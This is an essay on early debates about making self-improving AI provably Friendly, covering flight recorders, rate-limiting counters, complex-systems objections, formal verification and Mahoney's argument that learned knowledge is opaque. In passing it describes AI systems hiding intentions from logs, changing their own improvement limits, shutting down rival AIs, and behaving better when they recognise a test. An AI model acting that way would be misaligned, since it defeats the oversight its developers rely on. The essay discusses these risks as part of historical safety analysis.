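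The "poor man's flight recorder" was a subsystem that would write human-readable summaries of the AI's thoughts and save them to storage the AI could not alter. Yudkowsky said it would work only if the wish to hide something appeared at the level the log recorded, a person could recognise it there, and the log caught it before the AI acted. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Developers of today's networks can store exact copies of the weights and run them again, which gives them much of what the full flight recorder was meant to provide, but they can only partly interpret what they store.

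### The controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might become superhuman before the programmers had finished its goal system. A sudden takeoff depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its code, and he pointed out that neither depends on how much it has learned about Friendliness. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that could take off holds back while the programmers catch up.

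A primitive system could use a counter to limit how fast it improves itself. Suppose it normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If the count reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, the program pages the programmers and stops trying to improve itself. If another 1,000 improvements happen anyway, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour. In another version, the counter covers only changes that no programmer has approved, so that the system would not become unrecognisable while the staff were away for two weeks.

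The counter measures the number of improvements the AI makes but not their quality, so a few brilliant ones could get past it. Yudkowsky admitted this but thought the device offered 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. A mature AI could examine and change its own code, so it would have to agree to wait. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while it waited.

### An AI that reads its own blueprint

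*On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, August 2005) suggested that an AI with access to its own design might become safe without most of this apparatus. Loosemore imagined an AI whose only built-in motive is curiosity. It reads its blueprint and learns that it enjoys new knowledge because somebody installed a module for that. It realises that it could install other modules and come to enjoy anything at all, so it compares the motives it might choose. Some of them, such as a passion for making paperclips, could take it over and lead sooner or later to the end of all conscious life, as could having no morality at all. Compassion would prevent this by limiting its later choices. Loosemore expected the AI to lean slightly towards compassion because it owes its own thoughts to conscious beings, though he said that this was not a law of nature. It would then shut down any rival AIs until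 it could redesign their motives too.

Brian Atkins had objected that understanding its goals does not by itself make an AI want to change them. If it wants only to make paperclips, he asked, where in its software does it decide to override that goal? Loosemore answered with an example from his own life. He sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it afterwards, and would have switched off his anger for good if he could. He said this wish came from self-knowledge alone.

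The example supports Atkins. A father who regrets shouting at his son already cares about him, and that care is a motive just as his anger is. Loosemore's imaginary AI has no such motive. He said it had no feelings either way, but then had it prefer a universe with conscious beings. Yudkowsky also relied on the AI to repair its own goals, but only after the programmers had given it the wish to be Friendly.

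Loosemore kept to the general idea in a later paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he argued that the AIs in well-known disaster scenarios are logically incoherent. He thought a real AI of that kind would probably detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more stable and probably safer.

### Loosemore's case against guarantees

In 2001 Yudkowsky had not planned to prove that his design was safe. *Creating Friendly AI* repeats what he called the Law of Pragmatism, according to which anything with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. By September 2005 he was telling Loosemore that he had renounced his old ideas of "blind exploration" and would now understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. On 7 September Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, replied that this was impossible.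 His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some systems made of many simple parts that interact and adapt develop regular patterns in their overall behaviour.
2. Nobody can derive these patterns mathematically from the rules that the parts follow.
3. A machine that learns from the world and forms its own concepts will almost certainly be a system of this kind.
4. Its designers therefore cannot know how it will behave until they have built a complete version and let it grow up in a real environment.
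5. An absolute guarantee of Friendliness would require them to know this in advance, so they cannot give one.

Loosemore was criticizing people who gave a system's parts Bayesian rules because they wanted the whole to reason in a Bayesian way. The next day he added that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and had never seen one whose parts and whole behaved alike. He said such an AI would be an "utter freak", but he left room for "other indications of Friendliness" that fell short of a guarantee.

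His main example for the second premise was John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These simple rules generate gliders, five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid, and guns that fire a stream of gliders. Loosemore said that nobody would ever find a function that takes in the rules and produces all the regular forms.

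No general method can predict the fate of every pattern in Life. People have built working computers out of Life patterns, so such a method could also determine whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs. But people can still prove things about particular patterns. In a square of four live cells, each cell has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell next to the square has more than two live neighbours, so none comes alive. The local rules therefore keep the square the same for ever. The people who built computers in Life worked in a similar way, using patterns whose behaviour they understood and spacing them so that they met only where the design required it.

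The proof about the square holds only if nothing else reaches the square, since a stray glider can destroy it. An AI that learns from the real world cannot keep out unexpected inputs, so a guarantee about its goals would have to hold for all of them.

Rice's theorem makes precise the undecidability that Leitl had raised in 2000. It too allows proofs about particular programs, though people often cite it as a proof that nobody can verify an AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of an operating system whose implementation engineers have proved correct. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *design implement and verify* explained that programmers can produce such proofs because they develop an understanding of why the software works as they develop the software.

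Loosemore's claim about freaks also has a counterexample. In a Bayesian network, each unit can update its own probabilities using only messages from its neighbours. If the network has no loops, this local procedure gives exactly the same answer as applying Bayes's formula to the whole network. If there are loops, evidence can travel round them and be counted twice, so the answer may be wrong. A system and its parts can therefore both be Bayesian under the right restrictions. However, Loosemore had asked to see a system that invents its own concepts, which a network like this doesn't do.

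The third premise is the hardest to test, and Loosemore held it less firmly than his conclusion suggests. In a postscript reprinted in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he wrote that he was not saying a full Bayesian AI must be complex, only that there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be. This supports the claim that a guarantee is unlikely, but not that it is impossible. His opponents on the AGI list also attacked the premise. In *Richard Loosemore is at it again*, an exasperated subscriber reported him as saying that nobody can understand or design a system that has memory, adaptation, distinct individuals and non-linearity. Ordinary spam filters arguably have all four, and programmers design them routinely.

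Even if he was right about all this, a complex system might still be predictable in another way. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe emergence as the appearance of higher-level properties that a theory with far fewer variables can capture. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking any of its molecules. Someone might learn to predict a mind in the same way, but they would have to discover the higher-level laws by studying minds that already exist.

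### Wilson's answer

On 20 September, Wilson wrote that he and, to a lesser extent, the institute needed only the AI's "optimisation targets", the outcomes it works towards, to stay within a certain region as it changed itself. They did not need to predict what it would think or do, and he was happy for any amount of complexity to develop inside those limits. He said he wanted a technical argument because a goal system without strong constraints would probably develop unpredictably, and because people who feel confident that something will work but can't say technically why are usually wrong.

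Such an argument would require the AI to be Bayesian from the ground up and "causally clean". This requirement was broader than Yudkowsky's clean goal system because it covered every component of the mind. The design would restrict how components could interact, so that any combination of rational components would itself be rational. If that held at each level, nobody would have to derive the behaviour of the whole from a mass of unrestricted interactions, and Loosemore's argument would not apply. Restricting interactions in this way made it possible to build computers in Life, and chip designers rely on similar restrictions.

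Wilson said that the powerful techniques he knew of, including improved genetic algorithms, neural networks that change their own connections, and systems of interacting agents, were difficult or impossible to use in such a design. At first he thought this made a practical architecture impossible. After further research he believed all of them had good replacements, but he offered this only as a personal opinion.

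He thought someone could probably verify an AI's goals if computing power were unlimited. But he said nobody had shown that a design meeting the requirements could run on real hardware, and he knew of no one else working on that. If it turned out to be impossible, he thought developers should perhaps go ahead with the best probabilistic methods they had, but only after trying very hard to find such a design. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, Yudkowsky similarly urged people to study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible.

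Wilson also agreed that his approach was not the only way to build an AI. He wrote that people could probably build one by relying on emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. He considered this a "really bad idea" because the result was likely to be hostile to human goals.

In October, Loosemore proposed an experimental alternative. He wanted software that would let a researcher build 100 different designs for a mind, feed them the same data, compare how they behaved, and start on another 100 the following week. Wilson replied that nobody can invent that much complexity so quickly, so the 100 designs would have to be either very simple or very similar. He cited EURISKO, for which Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-made rules, as an earlier attempt at trial and error.

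Loosemore said that proofs were for mathematicians, and compared a proof about an AI's behaviour to a proof that no tree could evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson answered that an AI suited to formal verification would resemble software more than an organism. Loosemore then called the institute's work "armchair speculation". Wilson conceded that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI and wasn't working on one, but said that theories of that quality take years of hard work on simpler precursors. Neither man had built anything to support his case.

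### Unpredictable in principle or in practice

Goertzel tried to clarify the dispute with a definition, which Wilson quoted in his September message. Goertzel called an emergent phenomenon unpredictable if people could in principle predict it from the behaviour of the parts, but only with an extremely difficult computation. Loosemore made the stronger claim that for some systems no derivation exists.

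Goertzel's version is more accurate for an actual computer. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, told SL4 about a published proof that Turing's result applies only to machines with infinite memory. A finite machine without outside input has a limited number of states. If it returns to one of them, it will repeat itself forever, so someone could list all the states and work out whether it stops. But the list would be impractically long. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

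Loosemore later cited a physics result to support his stronger claim. The researchers had found properties of a system that seemed disconnected from its fundamental interactions. But the article he quoted also reported doubts about whether the result had any implications for finite systems, and Gu, one of the researchers, accepted that this was unclear.

For safety, a calculation that cannot finish before the universe ends is no better than having no calculation to do. Safety depends on whether programmers can choose a design that makes the calculation short, which was Wilson's whole project. Goertzel favoured part of it. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs* (2005), he said that verified software seemed to be a prerequisite for safe AGI, because a bug could otherwise stop a supposedly Friendly architecture from being Friendly. But he did not think that builders had to prove the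 whole design Friendly. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he reconstructed the institute's argument that an AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very suddenly, and would then probably have values that left no room for people. He said that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

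### Why a high probability might not be enough

On the AGI list, Wilson explained why he preferred proof to his own fallback. A hybrid theory would prove some constraints on the AI's behaviour and then calculate, perhaps with the help of experiments, that it would probably stay Friendly. The trouble is that a self-improving AI rewrites itself many times, and uncertainty accumulates. If each rewrite independently has probability p of preserving the goals, and nothing repairs a failure, the chance that they survive n rewrites is:

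pⁿ

If the goals have a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, they have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000, the programmers would need the chance for each rewrite to be about 99.999%. These figures assume that nothing repairs a failure, which is a strong assumption because Yudkowsky's design was meant to let the AI correct mistakes in its own goals. Wilson replied that an AI can repair its goals only if it has an accurate description of what they were supposed to be.

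### What came of the search for proof

Proof had this problem too. A self-improving AI might protect its goals by rewriting itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must establish that whatever the new one proves is true. But a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot establish this in general about its own proofs. The institute's researchers spent years looking for ways around this limit.

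In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a discussion with a grant-making organisation, Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope of approaching an AGI project at the last minute with results that would make its system safe. The builders would need to have worked with that level of concern for safety "from the ground up". The research agenda in *groundwork for agi safety engineering* included better tools for inspecting AI systems and better ways of designing complex systems so that people can readily verify them.

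By 2017, people working on proof were saying it was too early to apply it to AI in general. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a presentation with a co-author from MIRI, called proofs "premature" because the specifications for AI were still unclear. A proof shows that a system meets a specification, and nobody had written one for "good for humans". Wilson had called this issue Friendliness content and set it aside as a separate one. Kumar and Fallenstein still thought that highly reliable systems should have a formal argument behind them, and that formal methods could already help researchers study systems that reason about themselves.

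In December 2020, MIRI reported slow progress on the research programme it had begun in 2017. In January 2024, it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first, because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Meanwhile, other researchers had found ways to prove some properties of neural networks. A simple method tracks the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2x₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so y lies between 1.2 and 1.8. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Repeating the step through many layers gives ranges that are valid but often too wide to be useful. An exact method can separately check the cases where each unit's output is zero and where it is positive, but n units that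 could be either can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used an improved exact method to prove properties of 300-unit networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property was that a network would advise no manoeuvre if the other aircraft was far enough away. Later tools handle image classifiers with millions of weights. Most of the properties proved are narrow, such as that small changes to a picture won't change its label, and engineers can write them as inequalities between numbers. Computers have become much better at finding proofs, but nobody knows how to write a language model's goals as inequalities that a computer could try to prove.

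Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" try to get round this by proving something about the AI's effects instead of its goals. In the version that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, people supply a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in that model, or meets it with high enough probability. The AI can remain opaque because nobody acts on its output until the verifier has accepted the proof. Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has argued that the makers of self-driving vehicles should have to provide machine-checkable safety certificates, based on formal models of every level from the chips to society.

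This approach should work best where people already have accurate models, as they do for computer chips and much software. It is much harder to apply to an AI that gives advice, because the model would have to predict what people will do with the advice. A proof also doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out. For example, a proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would have missed the cells that affected the output without being connected to it.

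### How testing took the place of proof

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have not adopted any of these guarantees for whole systems. They train a model, test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, pay outsiders to attack it, and monitor how it behaves in use. Much of this is the black-box testing that Mahoney expected in 2006. It also resembles the fallback that Wilson described, except that he wanted developers to try very hard to find a verifiable design first. Most of these companies never tried, because the methods that worked were among those his requirements excluded.

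Tests can support a statistical claim. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about:

3 / n

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and a model that answers a million requests a day could then fail 1,000 times a day. More tests lower this limit, but the number needed soon becomes impractical when even one failure would be unacceptable. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. That assumption is wrong when people put the model to new uses, and badly wrong if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one.

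## Whether learned knowledge could be debugged

Mahoney's case for black-box testing came out of an argument on the AGI list in November 2006. On the 8th, Goertzel listed four ways to give a machine common sense: let it learn through a body, teach it in very simple English, teach it in an artificial language, or build a better database than Cyc. A subscriber replied with a fifth, to have it learn from a large collection of text such as the web. Over the following days Mahoney argued that any machine with enough common-sense knowledge to talk like a person would have too much for anyone to debug. Mark Waser and James Ratcliff disagreed, Waser somewhat heatedly.

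### A machine that predicts conversation

Mahoney's argument started from a definition of a language model. Let p(s) be the probability that a conversation between people begins with the string of text s. If Q is the dialogue so far, the machine chooses its answer A at random, with probability:

p(A | Q) = p(QA) / p(Q)

Here QA is the dialogue followed by the answer. Suppose that out of every billion conversations, 1,000 open with "What colour is the sky?" and 700 of those continue with "Blue". The probability of "Blue" is then 700 / 1,000, and the machine gives that answer 70% of the time, as often as people do.

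Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible conversations, so a program has to build them up one symbol at a time:

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁s₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next symbol given everything before it. Today's large language models calculate this probability, with words or parts of words as the symbols.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney (2006) explained in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that a machine that assigned the correct probability p(s) to every text s would pass, because its answers would be distributed exactly as a person's are. He measured progress towards this by file size. A program that assigns probability p(s) to a text can store it in about log₂(1/p(s)) bits, so a text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a text with a probability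 of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. Mahoney had already pointed out in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are ___".

### Where the billion bits came from

Mahoney put the size of a human-level language model at about 10⁹ bits, and several other rough estimates gave a similar figure. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine with 10⁹ bits of memory would pass his test in 50 years, though he didn't explain the number. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people hold about 10⁹ bits in long-term memory, based on how fast they learn and forget. Mahoney estimated that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. Claude Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed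 the next letter of a text, suggest that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a gigabyte of text, or 10⁹ characters, would compress to about 10⁹ bits.

At 150 words a minute for three hours a day, a person takes in about 59 million characters a year and reaches a gigabyte in 17 years, so Mahoney's lifetime figure was right to within a factor of about four.

He meant Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

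All these figures describe how much a person knows or hears, which may be more than a machine needs to converse. In 2006 Mahoney told Ratcliff that "anything smaller cannot work". In *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Mahoney (2009) told SL4 that the 10⁹ bits were needed to pick out one particular brain from all the others that behave differently. He supposed that "you could get by with less" if the aim was only to produce some brain that could pass the Turing test.

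He also admitted that he couldn't fully explain why the brain needs 10¹⁵ synapses to hold so little. In a simple model of memory, each synapse stores about 0.15 bits, which would give the brain a capacity 150,000 times his figure. He suggested that the brain might keep spare capacity in case of damage, and that it uses many neurons for low-level perception and smooth movement, which Landauer's memory tests didn't measure.

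### From size to opacity

Spread over several messages, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that talks as well as a person must contain about 10⁹ bits of knowledge.
2. That is as much as a human brain can store, so nobody can know everything the machine has learned.
3. Rewriting the knowledge in another notation doesn't help, because there is still just as much of it.
4. The machine is therefore opaque, which Mahoney defined on 14 November to mean that its makers can't do any better by examining or modifying its internals than by examining or modifying its training data.

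The definition is the most useful part because people can test it by giving two teams the same fault to correct, letting one change only the training data and the other only the internals, and comparing the results. If the second team never does better, the system is opaque. The result depends on the second team's tools, so an opaque system may stop being opaque as those tools improve.

"Models that are simple enough to debug are too simple to scale," Mahoney told Ratcliff. He was arguing against representing knowledge as labelled graphs, where each point stands for a word or concept and each link for a relation such as "is a" or "contains". Their designers liked to show how neatly such a graph could represent "the cat ate a mouse". Mahoney replied that a finished system with 10⁵ concepts, enough for a large vocabulary, would need about 10⁴ links from each concept, or 10⁹ in all. He thought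 it would be hopeless to build such a graph by hand, or to try to understand or debug it.

Mahoney's evidence on encoding knowledge by hand was Project Halo, which Ratcliff had brought up as an example of software that explains its answers. Vulcan Inc., the sponsor, had three teams encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in formal languages so that their programs could answer exam questions. Mahoney gave the effort as 28 person-months and assumed 1,000 bits of knowledge per page. Twenty-eight months of full-time work is about 280,000 minutes, and 70 pages hold 70,000 bits, so each bit took four minutes. He estimated that this was 2,500 times slower than conveying the same knowledge in ordinary language. At that rate, 10⁹ bits would take more than 30,000 person-years. Project members estimated the cost at about $10,000 a page for each team, which comes to $10 billion for 10⁹ bits.

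For that money, the project produced programs that did about as well as the average student who takes the exam. One team's program could handle only about 30% of the sample questions at first, and its engineers refined the knowledge base until it could handle about 70%. After the exam, project members went through every lost point and tried to identify the cause, which is the kind of debugging that Waser and Ratcliff wanted. Halo is good evidence that writing knowledge by hand is slow, but it doesn't show that people can't inspect knowledge that a machine has learned.

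### The analogy with Kolmogorov complexity

Mahoney supported his second step by saying that the brain can't understand itself for the same reason that a Turing machine can't simulate another one of greater Kolmogorov complexity. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing proved that a single, fairly simple one can simulate any other, however complex, if someone writes a description of the other machine on its tape. A simple machine can't produce that description from nothing. Similarly, a person can't hold 10⁹ bits of someone else's knowledge in their head along with their own, but they can keep it on a disk and use a computer to work through whichever part they need.

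*Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives Mahoney better support. Legg proved that powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily very complex. He also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about these algorithms once they are more than moderately complex. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short theory of everything an intelligent machine does, but looking up one thing the machine has learned doesn't require such a theory.

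Mahoney also tried to make the argument hold whatever the brain's capacity is. He said that a machine that stores less than a brain isn't an AGI, and that nobody can know everything about a machine that stores more. The first claim doesn't follow, because people judge general intelligence by what a machine can do, and much of what a brain stores, such as faces and how to swim, has little to do with conversation. The second is true but has little to do with size, since nobody knows everything that another person knows either, even when their brains are the same size.

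### What Waser and Ratcliff replied

Waser wrote that "given sufficient time, anything should be able to be understood and debugged", and asked for one counterexample. Mahoney offered Google, saying that nobody can predict the results of a search, even with full access to the company's servers. "When we build AGI, we will understand it the way we understand Google", he said, meaning that people would know how the learning works but could not predict or control the result.

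Waser answered the next morning that Google applies a fixed procedure to a database, so anyone with both can work out exactly what Google will return. He thought the same would be true of an AGI. Even if it made some decisions at random, its internal state would show that it had given one option a 60% chance and the other 40%. He added that Google does control its search engine, since it excludes sites that try to cheat and constantly adjusts its methods.

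The simple kind of document search that Mahoney had described to Ratcliff supports Waser. Each word in the query adds to a document's score:

score = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(N / n)

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If 100 documents out of a million contain "oleander", the logarithm of N/n (to base 10) is 4. A document that uses the word three times scores 12, and one that uses it once scores 4. Anyone can work out in a minute why the first ranked higher.

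Search is also an awkward example for Mahoney's definition. A basic index holds nothing that isn't in the documents, so editing the index gains nothing over editing them, and the system counts as opaque under that definition. Yet the system is very easy to correct, because deleting a false document removes it from the results. With a trained network, deleting one false page from the training data changes nothing until someone retrains the network, and even then it may learn the same falsehood from other pages.

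On the afternoon of 15 November, Mahoney restated his point, saying that people can know the learning algorithm but not what it has learned. He agreed that someone could model Google's server on a more powerful machine, but said that the simulation's result would be no easier to predict than the original search. If a robot sat in a corner instead of doing as it was told, he argued, its owner could only ask it why, hope for a sensible answer, and retrain it. He compared debugging the robot's reasoning to studying the firing of a driver's neurons to learn why he turned left.

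He gave up on the simulation too quickly. A copy is useful even to someone who can't predict what it will do, because they can see its answer before the real system acts. Developers do this whenever they test a model before release.

Waser called Mahoney's conclusion "absolute and total BS". He wrote that if neither the makers nor the AGI itself could debug what it had learned, correcting its mistakes and passing its knowledge on to others would be much harder. He accepted that the human brain is fairly opaque but saw no advantage in this, and he knew of no reason why intelligence should require it. He asked why he couldn't do the job himself with infinite time, "or even a moderately decent set of tools". Mahoney put Google's database at 10¹⁴ bits, which would take three million years to read at one bit per second, so Waser's case depended on the tools, which he didn't describe.

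Ratcliff objected that size is no barrier to looking inside. Wikipedia is huge and still growing, he wrote, but he could look in it and see that poison ivy causes rashes. Mahoney had no real answer. He agreed that people could sample, search, edit and run tests on the thousand or so books' worth of text that a machine would learn from, and said only that they couldn't read or know it all.

But Ratcliff's example assumes the point in dispute. He could find the fact about poison ivy because somebody had written it as an English sentence on a page with a title, and a neural network that has learned the same fact has no such page. Ratcliff expected people to be able to inspect the "logic" of an AGI even if they couldn't easily change it, and he relied on the machine to put that logic into readable form.

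### Four things people might want to do

Much of the disagreement arose because the participants treated several tasks as one. Mahoney was usually talking about knowing everything in the system, Ratcliff wanted to find a particular item, and Waser switched between debugging, predicting and setting limits.

| Task | Do 10⁹ bits rule it out? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing all of it | Yes, for one person's memory | A team that divides up the work |
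| Finding one item | No | Labels or another way to search |
| Predicting an answer | No | A copy of the system and time to run it |
| Bounding the behaviour | No | Limits on what the system can do, or a theory of how it behaves |

Even the first row is less clear than Mahoney thought. He based his figure of 10⁹ bits partly on an estimate of how much language a person takes in over a lifetime, so a person can evidently read that much. At two books a week, someone would finish a thousand in about ten years. They wouldn't remember all of it, but they wouldn't need to in order to debug it.

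The same is true of his graph. Someone checking one link per second without a break would need 32 years for all 10⁹ links, but less than three hours for the 10⁴ that belong to "whale". If the graph wrongly classed whales as fish, that person could find the mistake in an afternoon, provided the links had readable labels.

Waser's remark about limits went furthest beyond Mahoney's argument. He said that nobody precisely controls any immense and complex system, but that many such systems are "easily bounded", and he gave the example of the air in a room, which never all moves into one half. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all N of them are in the left half is:

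(1/2)ᴺ

This probability is about one in a thousand for ten molecules and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100, and a room holds vastly more. Estimating it doesn't require knowing where any molecule is. Wilson had asked for something similar on SL4 the year before, when he wanted limits on an AI's goals without having to predict its thoughts.

However, the calculation works only because the molecules move almost independently and physicists know the laws they follow. Nobody had comparable laws for an AGI, whose decisions would all draw on the same knowledge and goals. Google's search engine is bounded simply because it can only return a list of pages. An AGI that can write programs and send messages stays within limits only if somebody builds those limits into it or around it.

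### Large systems that people can debug and small ones they can't

The weakest step in Mahoney's argument is the last one, from "nobody can know everything it has learned" to "looking inside never beats editing the training data". The source code of the Linux kernel is a counterexample of almost exactly the size he had in mind. It now has about 40 million lines, which standard software compresses to roughly 10⁹ bits. No one has read it all, but programmers trace faults to particular lines and fix them every day. They can do this because other programmers divided the code into named parts and restricted how those parts interact.

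Mahoney gave a better reason for opacity almost in passing. As an example of his approach, he described a program that learned word associations from 50 million words of news and then took the analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Programs of this kind first make an enormous table of how strongly each word is associated with every other. A technique called singular value decomposition then reduces the table to a few hundred numbers for each word. If one word has the numbers a₁, a₂, … and another has b₁, b₂, …, the association between them is, in simplified form:

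a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Mahoney said that nobody could point to the numbers that represent the association between "cat" and "dog". This would be true even of a tiny example with six numbers, in which "cat" is (3, 1), "dog" is (2, 1) and "lion" is (3, 2). The association between cat and dog is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and between cat and lion it is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. None of the six numbers is itself the association between cat and dog. Someone who thinks that association is too strong can reduce it to 4 by halving the first number for "cat", but this also reduces the association between cat and lion to 6.5.

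In the original table, each association had its own entry, so an editor could have changed it alone. Sharing numbers between associations also makes the method useful. In another of Mahoney's examples, a program that has seen "star" near "moon" and "moon" near "night" can predict "night" after "star", even if it has never seen those two words together. It can generalise because each number affects many associations, which is also why changing a number to edit one association alters others.

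Size matters less for debugging a system than whether each piece of knowledge has its own place that people can find, so an enormous system can be debuggable and a tiny one can be hard to edit cleanly. In large neural networks, pieces of knowledge are hard to separate and hard to find. Still, representing a word with several hundred numbers makes it easier to change one association while keeping a few others steady, and researchers have since made such edits in large networks, with side effects.

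A few days after the exchange with Waser, Mahoney gave a reason to expect that such edits might work, though he didn't connect it with his claim that debugging was pointless. He told the list that there must be a limit to how interconnected an AI's knowledge can be, since otherwise small updates would cause large changes in behaviour. He compared this to Stuart Kauffman's experiments with randomly connected logic gates, in which the networks went from stable to chaotic as the number of inputs per gate rose from two to three. If an AI has to remain stable, someone who finds the right place to make a small change has a fair chance of leaving the rest intact.

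### Mahoney's recipe and today's language models

Instead of a readable knowledge base, Mahoney proposed four steps: choose a test score, develop a theory of learning, assemble about 10⁹ bits of training and test data, and tune the learning model to improve the score. Ratcliff said this would work only in narrow areas such as vision and character recognition, where the training data include full examples and the outcome is easy to grade. He thought nobody could create a training set with thousands of examples of every piece of common sense.

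In fact people had already written one, and developers only had to collect it from the web. The grading problem also went away, because when a model predicts the next word of a text, the text itself contains the right answer. The score that developers use is the average of:

log(1 / probability the model gave to the actual next word)

Mahoney wanted to measure this same quantity by compressing files. Tuning, his last step, means adjusting the weights by gradient descent. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers then add a stage that the recipe lacks. They train the model on examples of good answers and on human ratings.

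The theory of learning is the step that has gone least according to plan. Developers have a procedure that works and some formulas for how well it works, but no full explanation of why. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the average error roughly followed:

error = E + A / N⁰·³⁴ + B / D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. E is the error that no model can remove, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. Doubling the training text shrinks the last term by about 18%. A company can use a formula like this to estimate a model's average error before paying to train it, but not to predict which facts the model will get wrong. Mahoney had expected much the same, saying that people would understand the learning without knowing what was learned.

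### What the estimate missed

The amounts of text and the sizes of the models were very different from what he expected. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters of English on average.

| System | Training text | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney's estimate (2006) | 0.25 billion tokens | 10⁹ bits |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 175 billion weights |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | over 15 trillion tokens | 405 billion weights |
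| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion weights |

The companies with the strongest models no longer publish these figures, so the table uses models whose makers did. John Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which lets us compare weights with bits. By that measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model can hold about 1.5 × 10¹² bits, or 1,500 times Mahoney's figure.

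That model does roughly match people at the Turing test. *Large language models pass the Turing test* describes an experiment in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. This supports Mahoney's belief that a machine could learn to pass from text alone, though both models were trained further after learning to predict text.

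The result gives less support to his link between passing the test and 10⁹ bits. Judges took ELIZA, a small hand-written program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 21%. GPT-4o contains far more knowledge than ELIZA, so the test evidently measures how well a machine acts like a person as well as how much knowledge it has.

Mahoney's estimate looks more accurate for a model that can only hold a conversation. The smallest version of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.2 chats fluently with 1.2 billion weights, which by the same measure hold about four times his 10⁹ bits. But Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 36,000 times the text he had allowed for. He had assumed a machine would need about as much language as a person hears. Present training methods need far more, perhaps because people also learn from their other senses and start with a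 brain shaped by evolution. Companies also want models to know law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which is more than any one person knows.

Mahoney's clearest mistake was his reason for not using more text. With a much larger collection, he wrote, a program could count how often a sentence occurred instead of learning grammar and meaning, and this would lead to "inferior models". Engineers at Google did build counting models in 2007, from up to 2 trillion tokens, and used them to improve machine translation. But with a vocabulary of 10⁵ words there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 words, so most sentences of that length will be new to a program however much text it has processed, and counting can't predict them. Neural networks had to learn more general patterns to do so, and they got better at it with more text.

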